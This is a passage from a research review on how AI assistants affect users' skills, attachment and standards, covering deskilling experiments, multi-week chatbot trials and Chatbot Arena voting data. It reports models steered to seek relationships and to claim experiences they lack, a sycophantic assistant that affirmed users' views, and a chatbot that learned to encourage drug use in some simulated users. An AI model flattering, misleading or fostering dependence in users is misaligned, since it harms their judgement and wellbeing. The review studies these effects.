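Skipped fraction problems counted as wrong, so part of the drop in correct answers was a drop in effort. In each fraction experiment, the extra skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in correct answers. It is also hard to tell a lasting loss of persistence from a passing mood. Participants may have been annoyed at losing a tool that solved everything, and they could skip problems without losing money. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted even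 a few hours.

They suggest that AI conditions people to expect immediate answers. In their account, people revise their idea of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder, and miss the chance to find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments measured only whether people solved or skipped problems. A follow-up could ask people how long they expect a problem to take and see whether that estimate falls after practice with AI.

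### Taking answers and asking for hints

After the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. This suggests that the harm comes from taking answers, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't causal.

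The remaining 12% reported not using the assistant at all, so they practised in nearly the same way as the control group. Yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group. More capable or determined people therefore seem to have avoided the assistant, and some of the answer-takers' poor results probably reflect these differences in ability or determination. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start, but so few easy problems can't distinguish between people very well.

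*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar pattern among 52 programmers. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. On a quiz without AI, this group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

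The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The gap in quiz scores was largest for questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They expect a greater loss with coding agents, which don't require users to think so carefully about what to ask.

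The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted AI users into six groups. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and their three groups each averaged below 40% on the quiz. The other twelve asked for explanations or asked about concepts, and their groups each averaged 65% or more. Two of these twelve had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked. They averaged 86%, compared with 39% for the four people who just pasted code in. The groups were small and people were not randomly assigned to these habits, so the pattern is only a promising idea to test in a larger experiment.

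In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the online participants told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied largely on asking people not to use AI, so some people in both groups may have had help during the final test, which could have made the measured gap larger or smaller.

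### Two experiments with weaker effects

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) also tested people on fractions, this time 704 people in Britain, and found no clear harm from access to AI. After ten practice problems, people who had used an ordinary assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and people who had worked alone solved 65%. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, this result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 5. It conflicts with the 17-point gap in Liu and colleagues' first experiment but not with the 6-point gap in their second. Maier and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect one and a half times the size of that second one, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the second.

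The assistant also differed in that it offered only guidance unless people explicitly asked for the answer. Only 39% ever asked for a complete answer. Participants also knew that an unaided test was coming. An assistant that leaves the work to the user by default may do less damage than one that hands over solutions, even if both will give the same answer on request.

Maier and colleagues gave some participants feedback after each practice problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and pointed out something to notice about their own understanding. It roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Test scores rose from roughly 60% to 65%, about the level of people who had practised without AI. The evidence for this improvement is borderline, because the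 researchers tested only for a benefit and a conventional two-sided test would just miss significance.

The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so the result is better evidence than people's reports of their own habits. It still doesn't show that taking fewer answers caused all of the improvement. Requests for complete answers fell by only about five percentage points. Based on the correlation between such requests and test scores in this study, that drop should have raised the odds of solving a problem by about 20%. The rest of the improvement may be chance, or the feedback may have made people think harder about the fractions. Another group earned fewer points for correct answers when they had taken more help. They used the assistant less but did no better on the test.

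*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), used logic puzzles in which 124 people had to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for twenty, then worked alone again. During practice, one group had no help. The other two groups could reveal the position of one object in exchange for losing points, with a small penalty for one group and a larger penalty for the other. In the final round, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the small-penalty group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no help and 87 for the larger-penalty group.

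The researchers also report that people who had asked for help placed 3.4 objects correctly per minute in the final round, against 3.9 for everyone else. This comparison is much weaker because, although access to help and its price were randomly assigned, people decided for themselves whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to. The same caution applies to the finding that people who spent more of their time working before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. The help also differed from a chat assistant's because it gave away a piece of the answer without any reasoning.

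### Lost skill or missed learning

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define a "skilling effect" that captures what these experiments try to measure. They have in mind people who make a series of decisions, such as doctors diagnosing patients, but the definition works for practice problems too. If $Y_t$ is how well a person does on task $t$, the skilling effect is the average of

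$$Y_t(\text{helped before } t,\ \text{alone at } t) - Y_t(\text{alone throughout}).$$

A negative value means people do worse alone than they would have if they had never had help. Wang and Baiocchi take this as a sign of deskilling, but in this form the measure doesn't distinguish losing a skill from failing to gain one, because the people who worked alone may have improved in the meantime.

Suppose both groups would score 60 before practice. After practice, people who worked alone score 75 and people who used AI score 65. The skilling effect, which is the difference between the groups, is −10, even though the AI users improved by 5 points. If the AI users had scored 50, the effect would be −25 and they would have lost 10 points. To show that people lost skill, a study therefore also needs their scores from an equally difficult test taken before practice.

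| Experiment | Worse than people without AI? | Earlier unaided score | Lost skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes, with GPT Base | The 17% is a gap between groups | Not shown |
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions | Yes, but with uneven dropout | None | Not shown |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions | Yes | From easier problems | Not shown |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Yes | One question, which everyone kept in the sample got right | Not shown |
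| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | Nobody had used the library | No, missed learning |
| Maier and colleagues | Not significantly | None | Not shown |
| Wu and colleagues | Slower with cheap help, equally accurate | From similar puzzles | No, nearly everyone improved |

The second fraction experiment comes closest to showing a loss of skill. Answer-takers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the opening one, which Liu and colleagues describe as a decline. But the final test was harder, since two of its three problems took more than one step and the opening problems each took only one. The control group's score barely changed despite this, so practice had probably helped that group. The answer-takers may have been just as good at fractions as when they arrived and scored lower only because the problems were harder.

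This makes sense for a 15-minute session. Most adults learned fractions years ago, and copying a dozen answers is unlikely to make them forget, but it could easily deprive them of a refresher. Models of skill decay describe a much slower process, which none of these experiments ran long enough to test.

### More dependent, or easier to satisfy?

None of the experiments had people judge the same answers before and after practising with AI, so they provide at most indirect evidence about whether AI lowers standards. The evidence about reliance is more direct, because someone who gives up on a problem sooner will probably turn to an assistant sooner if she has one. She would then be easier to satisfy in the sense of using it more, even if she still insisted on correct answers.

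To test this, researchers would have to give the assistant back after taking it away. Wang and Baiocchi define a suitable comparison, the "habituation effect", between people who have had help all along and people who are getting it for the first time, while both have it. After the unaided test, Liu and colleagues could have given everyone the assistant and measured how quickly each group asked for a complete answer.

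If people come to expect immediate answers, they may also become harder to please in some ways, with less patience for an assistant that responds to a question with another question. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, so an assistant that taught people more could get lower ratings. The students in Turkey are a partial counterexample, because those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better than the others, although their exam scores were about the same.

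Missed learning can affect what people accept if it leaves them unable to check the work. Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors is the most worrying here, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, argues that people will still need such skills to catch mistakes in AI-written code. Programmers can at least test their code by running it, which a student copying a solution can't do. Users of GPT Base copied answers from a tool that was wrong about half the time and believed they had learned as much as their classmates. They may have been satisfied with the tool because they couldn't tell how poor it was, but the results don't show whether they became less demanding over the four sessions.

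After practice, researchers in these experiments could also show everyone the same worked solutions, some of them wrong, and ask which ones they would accept. If people who had practised with AI accepted more of the wrong ones, learning less would have made them easier to satisfy. Researchers could then point out the errors and ask again, which would help to distinguish failing to notice errors from having lower standards.

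The experiments also provide no evidence that training led an assistant to cause these changes. Bastani and colleagues' two tools both used GPT-4, and giving one of them different instructions and the correct solutions was enough to remove most of the harm. Liu and colleagues supplied GPT-5 with the solutions to every problem, and participants could get them by asking. Any change in their participants was a side effect of easy answers and did not benefit the assistant.

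## Randomised trials that last several weeks

People's tastes have little time to change during fifteen minutes of practising fractions. In four recent trials, people talked to an AI model repeatedly for between five days and four weeks. The underlying model stayed the same, so any change in their ratings of it must have come from the people themselves, how they used it or what they talked about.

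### A month with a warmer or colder model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how far the model behaved like someone looking for a friend, a trait they call relationship-seeking. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences it couldn't have had and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal.

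To do this, they adjusted the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. They trained one extra list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies. Adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. If $h$ is the model's activation at the chosen layer and $v$ is the vector, the model continues with

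$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

Participants were randomly assigned to one of five values of $\lambda$: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The study used a steering vector instead of a simpler written instruction because users can override an instruction during a conversation. When a simulated user asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. The vector also made the model more sycophantic on standard tests, so some of its effect on people may come from agreement rather than warmth.

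The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session or month-long study, so comparisons between the two are less reliable than comparisons within either.

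After each conversation, people rated their model from 0 to 100. In the first session, relationship-seeking models ($\lambda$ above zero) were rated 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding models ($\lambda$ below zero). By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both and stayed level over the month, although they fell for emotional conversations relative to policy debates.

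Over the month, people became slightly harder to please with a warm model and slightly easier to please with a cold one. Each of these changes in engagingness was only three or four points, but general boredom with the study can't explain both, because they go in opposite directions.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but someone may reach for her phone forty times a day and enjoy hardly any of it. Kirk and colleagues think relationship-seeking models can cause a mild version of this mismatch.

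The main measure of wanting was separation distress, measured each week as how sad people felt that their conversations were over. It averaged six points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. It also rose by about two points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with more relationship-seeking models. People felt less understood by the model as the weeks went by, and this decline was also faster with more relationship-seeking models.

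Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good. The question may have meant something different by then, since earlier in the month they would talk to it again on Monday. Sadness about losing the model is also an imperfect measure of how much someone wants to keep using it.

At the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking models also rated themselves more likely to seek AI companionship. The difference was 5.8 points out of 100, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the one-session study, the type of model made no significant difference to this rating a month later, which suggests the effect depends on repeated use.

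Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice those in the one-session study, but relationship-seeking models didn't get significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones.

The topic of conversation had a clearer effect on reliance, a measure that combined wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and having used its information or advice. People who discussed personal topics scored 7 points higher than policy debaters in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the growing difference can be attributed to the topic. The difference is less surprising given that a debate about UK policy gives people little advice to act on.

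Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking for the model and their separation distress rose or fell. About 23% came to like the model less but miss it more. Random variation in ratings would put some people in this group anyway, so the comparison between models is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into this group. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more for every 11 people.

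Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship were highest at a warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Relationship-seeking models briefly lifted people's mood after a conversation, but a month of use made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

### Rewarding approval or return visits

Users rated the relationship-seeking model 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding one in the first session, but only 4 points higher in the twentieth. If both models' ratings kept changing at a constant rate, the advantage would disappear early in the seventh week, although nobody has run the trial for that long. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief comparisons developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

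The second company judges the models by whether people come back. Its reason to choose the relationship-seeking model may grow stronger over time if people who would miss a model return to it more often. The trial can't confirm that they do, because participants were paid to follow a fixed schedule. It measured how people felt about continuing, but not whether they would have come back on their own.

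In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users of relationship-seeking models may have come to approve of them less but want more strongly to keep using them. If so, rewarding a model for approval over a longer period would discourage relationship-seeking, while rewarding it for return visits over that period would encourage it. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could lead to quite different models, depending on whether it measures approval or return visits.

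### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked at dependence more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomised whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended.

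None of the treatments had a significant effect on people's emotional dependence on the chatbot, their loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, or problematic use, which includes compulsive use. The treatments did change the conversations, but apparently not these outcomes.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted it more, or were more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more dependent on it. These are correlations. Heavy use may make people dependent, but people who are becoming dependent will also use a chatbot more, and a period of loneliness could cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomise how much people use the chatbot.

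*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same trial and reports a similar correlation among ordinary ChatGPT users. It also reports that voice was associated with better well-being after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But voice may itself have affected how long people talked. Suppose an engaging voice keeps even contented people talking for an hour, while only lonely people type for that long. Among people who use the chatbot for an hour, the voice group will then look happier, even if voice had no effect on anyone's well-being.

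Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content in conversations, so the lack of an average effect across 981 people doesn't rule out a substantial effect on a few of them. The same difficulty arises with the chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in only 2% of its simulated users.

### When every group changes

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether personalisation makes people feel closer to a chatbot or rely on it more. Their trial at Google DeepMind lasted only five days, so it can show early changes at most. The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting advice about their relationships. One version of the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and a third had no personal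 information.

With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and more useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups. From the first session to the fifth, closeness rose by an estimated 0.60 points without personalisation, 0.72 with memory and 0.52 with the questionnaire. These differences were not statistically significant.

Because Akbulut and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, the estimated effect of memory on the rise in closeness is the difference between the groups,

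$$0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12,$$

and not the whole 0.72. The other 0.60 also appeared in people whose chatbot remembered nothing, so memory can't have been responsible for it. Repeated contact with a chatbot might be. But people may also have learned to ask better questions, or the later topics may have led to more intimate conversations. They weren't simply giving higher ratings to everything, because their ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed flat.

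Members of a useful comparison group would answer the same daily questions about their relationships but first use the chatbot on day five. Comparing their ratings with those of people on their fifth session would give something close to the habituation effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. A group without AI wouldn't settle the question, since its members would have no chatbot to rate.

A real difference between groups can have a cause other than the one a group's name suggests. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group, but the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions on how to personalise replies may have been the cause.

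### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o four times a week. It affirmed the first group's views, stayed neutral with the second group and challenged the third. A fourth group had no assigned AI and only answered surveys at the start and end. The researchers chose topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where people might be making a mistake and too much agreement could do harm.

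People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. This 0.37-point difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick response to the assistant's manner than a gradual change. The study had no exact baseline for this measure, because the opening survey asked about AI chatbots in general.

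People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an assistant that makes people feel understood without effort raises the standard they apply to friends and family. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, and the evidence for this explanation is partly correlational. If the explanation is right, people had become harder to please, at least for their friends and family. An assistant that competes with them could benefit even if users' standards for it stayed the same.

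People may also prefer a sycophantic assistant from the start. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen version understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. As with confident answers, this existing preference could be enough to reward sycophancy.

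*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) later analysed over 95,000 messages from the three-week trial. The researchers used a language model to identify messages in which people handed a personal judgement or decision to the AI, such as by asking whether they were being unreasonable or what they should do. The share of these messages rose significantly over the three weeks in the sycophantic group ($p=0.03$), but not in the challenging group ($p=0.06$) or the neutral one ($p=0.19$).

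Cheng and colleagues compared the trends with each other and found no sign that sycophancy made people increasingly dependent on an assistant's judgement ($p=0.990$). Testing each trend separately can't show whether sycophancy made a difference, because a trend that just reaches statistical significance can be almost the same size as one that just misses it.

The average share of these messages did differ, at 5.4% in the sycophantic group, 5.5% in the challenging group and 4.4% in the neutral one, or about one extra request per hundred messages. Since the challenging version had the same effect as the sycophantic one, the explanation can't simply be that people ask more of an assistant that agrees with them.

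### Training rewards and standards for answers

In all four trials, researchers set the assistant's behaviour directly, through a steering vector, instructions or a choice of voice. No trial compared models trained on different rewards, such as one rewarded for a single reply and another for approval a month later. The trials can therefore show that an assistant's behaviour affects people, but not that training would lead an assistant to exploit those effects.

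Kirk and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about training. They had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking, and the scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28 in their trial, not far below the 0.5 that people liked best. Training on users' approval could produce this trend, but developers could also have made their products friendlier on purpose.

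The trials also provide little evidence about people's standards for factual answers. Participants rated conversations about personal matters or policy, but researchers didn't have them judge the same set of right and wrong answers at the start and end. Participants' ratings of the assistant's usefulness are at best a rough substitute for such a test.

| Trial | Sessions | Usefulness or helpfulness | Feeling close to or understood by the AI |
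|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 5 in five days | Rose | Rose |
| Sycophancy | 12 in three weeks | Did not rise | Rose with the sycophantic and neutral versions |
| Relationship-seeking | 20 in four weeks | Steady overall | Fell |

If people's standards for advice fell quickly, their ratings of an unchanged assistant should keep rising. Ratings of usefulness rose only in the shortest trial, where people may still have been learning how to use the chatbot. These results are weak evidence against a rapid fall in standards for advice, and even weaker evidence about whether people would become more willing to accept a wrong date or a bad summary of a contract.

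Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing what people would accept. After the fifth and final session, they asked participants to think of alternative uses for a household object while the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. Those who had used a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the others. But the researchers ran this task only once, so they couldn't tell whether five days with a chatbot had made people less critical.

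## Whether standards fall: votes on unchanged models

A trial that lasts a few weeks can easily miss a slow change in people's standards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used more than a year of votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena to study how people's verdicts on unchanged models shifted over time. The verdicts became steadily harsher, which is the opposite of what falling standards would produce.

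On Arena, a visitor writes a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation is unlikely to influence the vote. The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of fixed model versions. Some were dated versions that companies such as OpenAI publish as unchanging. Others had publicly released weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The researchers excluded models listed under product names that a company can reassign to a newer model.

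### Why the pair has to stay the same

Suppose a voter perceives the quality of the two answers as $q_a$ and $q_b$, and her standard is $r$. She votes "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

A voter who would rate two answers 5 and 7 out of 10 picks the second if her standard is 6. If her standard is 8, she rejects both, although she still thinks the second is better.

Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved so much that an average one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the first. People may have started to want more, but they may also have asked harder questions. To narrow this down, Chen and colleagues fitted

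$$P(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \cdot \text{months}.$$

Each pair of models has its own base level $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the average monthly change in votes on the same pair. Since neither model in a pair changes, improvements in the models can't affect $\beta$. But $\beta$ can rise because voters raise their standards or notice more flaws, because they ask different questions, or because the site runs or displays the models differently.

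### Harsher verdicts and a stable ranking

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. Most pairs met for only a few months, so the monthly figure combines many short, overlapping records. As a simpler check, the researchers looked at the fourteen pairs that people had judged at least fifty times in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen pairs, and overall it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

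In 2024, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That share stayed flat, with an uncertainty of about two points either way, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. If people had simply become careless, they would have picked the stronger model less often. In 2023, when there were far fewer votes, the stronger model's share fell for several months and then partly recovered.

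The stable ranking can't show whether voters came to give confidence more weight relative to correctness. Chen and colleagues used the votes to decide which model was stronger, so a model that won by sounding sure would count as strong. A large shift in voters' preferences would probably have changed the ranking, but opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out in the average.

A change in who visited the site doesn't explain the whole rise either. The researchers compared each voter's votes over time among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, and found that "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.90 points a month. In a much smaller group who judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rate rose by 2.30 points a month.

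Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher. With each later month of arrival, a person's first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Later arrivals may have already used better assistants elsewhere, or they may have been different kinds of people.

Seeing one strong model didn't make people harsher in their next vote. This suggests that the rise in standards comes from experience built up over time more than from a brief reaction to an impressive answer.

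### Questions, servers and the voting page

Changes in the questions, in how the models ran or in the voting page could also have caused more rejections. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by adjusting for measured differences or leaving out some votes.

| Votes used or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, subject and difficulty of the prompt | 1.63 |
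| Easy English prompts, one message only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Final week left out | 1.56 |

The rise persists in every row, but a change in prompts is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because the vote log contains no text. Someone who learns that models struggle to count the letters in a word might start asking every model to do it. That question could be labelled as easy, and it would lead to more rejections even if her standard stayed the same. When the researchers used only prompts that recurred very often, they found a similar rise of 1.61 points, but they had too few votes to be confident that it was above zero. The measured features of prompts explained only about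 2% of the variation in votes, but the researchers estimate that prompts could account for the whole trend only if a full description of them explained about twelve times as much.

A fixed model can still run with new instructions or a new limit on answer length. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked passed their test for stable answer length. Answers from one fixed Llama model, for example, became about 6% longer each month, even after the researchers adjusted for its opponents and the length and language of the prompts. Among pairs of stable models, the rise was about a third smaller but still clear.

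The final week is also odd, because traffic jumped on 7 August 2024 and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by almost nine points at the same time. People's standards are unlikely to change that much overnight, so the people voting or the site had probably changed. Leaving out that week lowers the monthly rise only slightly, but the jump shows that these votes can shift a lot for reasons other than a slow change in standards.

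As a last check, the researchers took each model in turn and used votes on pairs without it to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, then subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average monthly rise for 18 frequently judged models from 1.40 points to 0.19, so the models didn't each get worse for separate reasons. The check doesn't distinguish higher standards from harder questions, since harder questions could also affect every model.

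Together, the checks are good evidence that voters became harder to satisfy, but the rate is less certain. Reasonable estimates range from about one to two points a month, depending on how strictly one tries to exclude other causes.

### What people compare an answer with

Psychologists have long suspected that satisfaction depends on what people are used to. Richard Oliver put forward an influential version of this idea, now called expectation-confirmation theory, in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), which tested it on people who did and didn't get a flu vaccination. In the theory, satisfaction depends both on what people expected and on whether the product turned out better or worse. A simple way to write this is

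$$\text{satisfaction} = \alpha E + \delta(P - E),$$

where $E$ is the quality a person expected, $P$ is the quality she perceived, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are positive weights. The gap $P-E$ is positive when the product does better than expected. Expectations also enter directly, because someone who expects an answer to be good may see it in a better light. If $\delta$ is larger than $\alpha$, raising expectations makes people less satisfied with the same perceived quality. If $\alpha$ is larger, it makes them more satisfied.

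To see how the gap changes over time, suppose an assistant's quality and its user's expectation both start at 60 out of 100, and each month her expectation moves halfway toward the quality she last experienced. In the last row, she also uses rival assistants, and her expectation follows their quality instead. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happens | Gap in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
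|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant improves by 2 points a month | +2 | +3 | +3.5 | +3.9 |
| The assistant stays the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant gets worse by 2 points a month | −2 | −3 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| The assistant gets worse by 10 points at once | −10 | −5 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| The assistant stays the same while rivals improve by 2 points a month | 0 | −1 | −2.5 | −8.1 |

If an assistant improves steadily, its user stays pleasantly surprised, but her surprise doesn't grow, because her expectations rise too. If the assistant stops improving, her surprise wears off within a few months. Arena as a whole somewhat resembles the case of steady improvement, since the models kept improving while the share of rejected pairs ended about where it started.

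Votes on unchanged models look more like the last row. Chen and colleagues explain them with the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people judge each thing against a reference point formed from everything similar they have experienced. Better answers from any model would therefore make an old model's answers look worse.

By the same reasoning, standards could also fall. In the fourth row, the user is almost as satisfied in the sixth month as she was at the start, although her assistant is ten points worse. She has become easier to satisfy, like the user in the earlier example whose standard fell after three sessions of easy answers. Because the assistant declines by only two points a month, the gap between its quality and her expectations never exceeds four points. This holds only if she keeps using the assistant and has little else to compare it with. Chen and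 colleagues also cite research showing that disappointments affect satisfaction more than pleasant surprises do, so a company that let quality slip might lose more than the table suggests.

The Arena votes count against the prediction that people's standards would fall during that period, but they support one of the assumptions behind it. The recommender models depend on people's preferences shifting with what they are shown. Standards on Arena do seem to have shifted, but upward, probably because people were seeing better and better answers. Nobody knows whether they would fall as readily.

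### Would a loyal user become pickier too?

Arena shows its voters many models, and they choose to spend their time comparing them. Someone who uses one assistant for everything may have no other answers to compare with. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people who used AI chat products in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two products in the previous six months. But the survey recruited mainly from technology groups on Reddit and professional networks, where people are especially likely to try several.

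ChatGPT users in the survey who had started with it rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that a person's first assistant sets their expectations for later ones. That would fit the theory, but people who started elsewhere may have kept a favourite assistant and used ChatGPT only for tasks the favourite handled badly.

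People who used more products were less satisfied with Claude, as one would expect if comparisons raise standards. But only 45 people rated Claude, the pattern wasn't statistically significant for ChatGPT or Gemini, and dissatisfied people have more reason to try alternatives. People who had used ChatGPT longer were slightly more satisfied with it. That looks like the opposite of the Arena result, but people who disliked ChatGPT had probably stopped using it.

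Another weakness of the Arena study is how it identifies voters. The site's records use network addresses, so several members of a household can look like one voter, and an experienced voter who moves to another network can look like a newcomer. Some of the changes measured within a voter are therefore differences between people. Neither problem obviously creates a rise by itself, but both make it harder to tell how much an individual changed.

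The votes also can't show whether people raised their standards or just checked answers more closely. Someone may become harder to satisfy because she now wants fuller explanations, or because she has learned to spot invented references, which she would never have knowingly accepted. She could also become fussier about layout or length while remaining easy to fool about facts. Experts didn't grade the answers, so the study can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong ones.

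The votes end in August 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and standards may have risen with them or levelled off. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of about 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025. This release includes the text, so researchers could look for repeated questions and check answers for errors. But directly comparing its share of "both are bad" votes with the 2024 share would be misleading, because the site had introduced a new page that lets people continue a conversation after voting, and the share of hard and coding questions had grown.

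### Ratings that follow expectations

Outside Arena, people usually know which assistant they are using. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), tested how much this matters. In the experiment, 162 Americans each read a page introducing the model they would use, which was one of six from the GPT and Claude families. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a more capable model for another third, and described a less capable one for the rest. They then worked with the model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

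Before they started, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. After the three tasks, both groups' ratings had moved closer to the models' real abilities, but the group that had read the flattering description still gave higher ratings. That group had used weaker models on average, because a model can only be oversold if a better one exists. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people had actually used, and the description made no significant difference.

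Changes in people's ratings were closely related to whether the model had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for intelligence. The corresponding coefficients for the quality of their work were −0.01 and 0.11, and neither was statistically significant. This comparison probably understates how much quality matters. People who say that a model exceeded their expectations are nearly saying that their opinion of it improved. Also, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, who agreed only modestly with one another. Such noise would hide part of any real relationship between quality and ratings.

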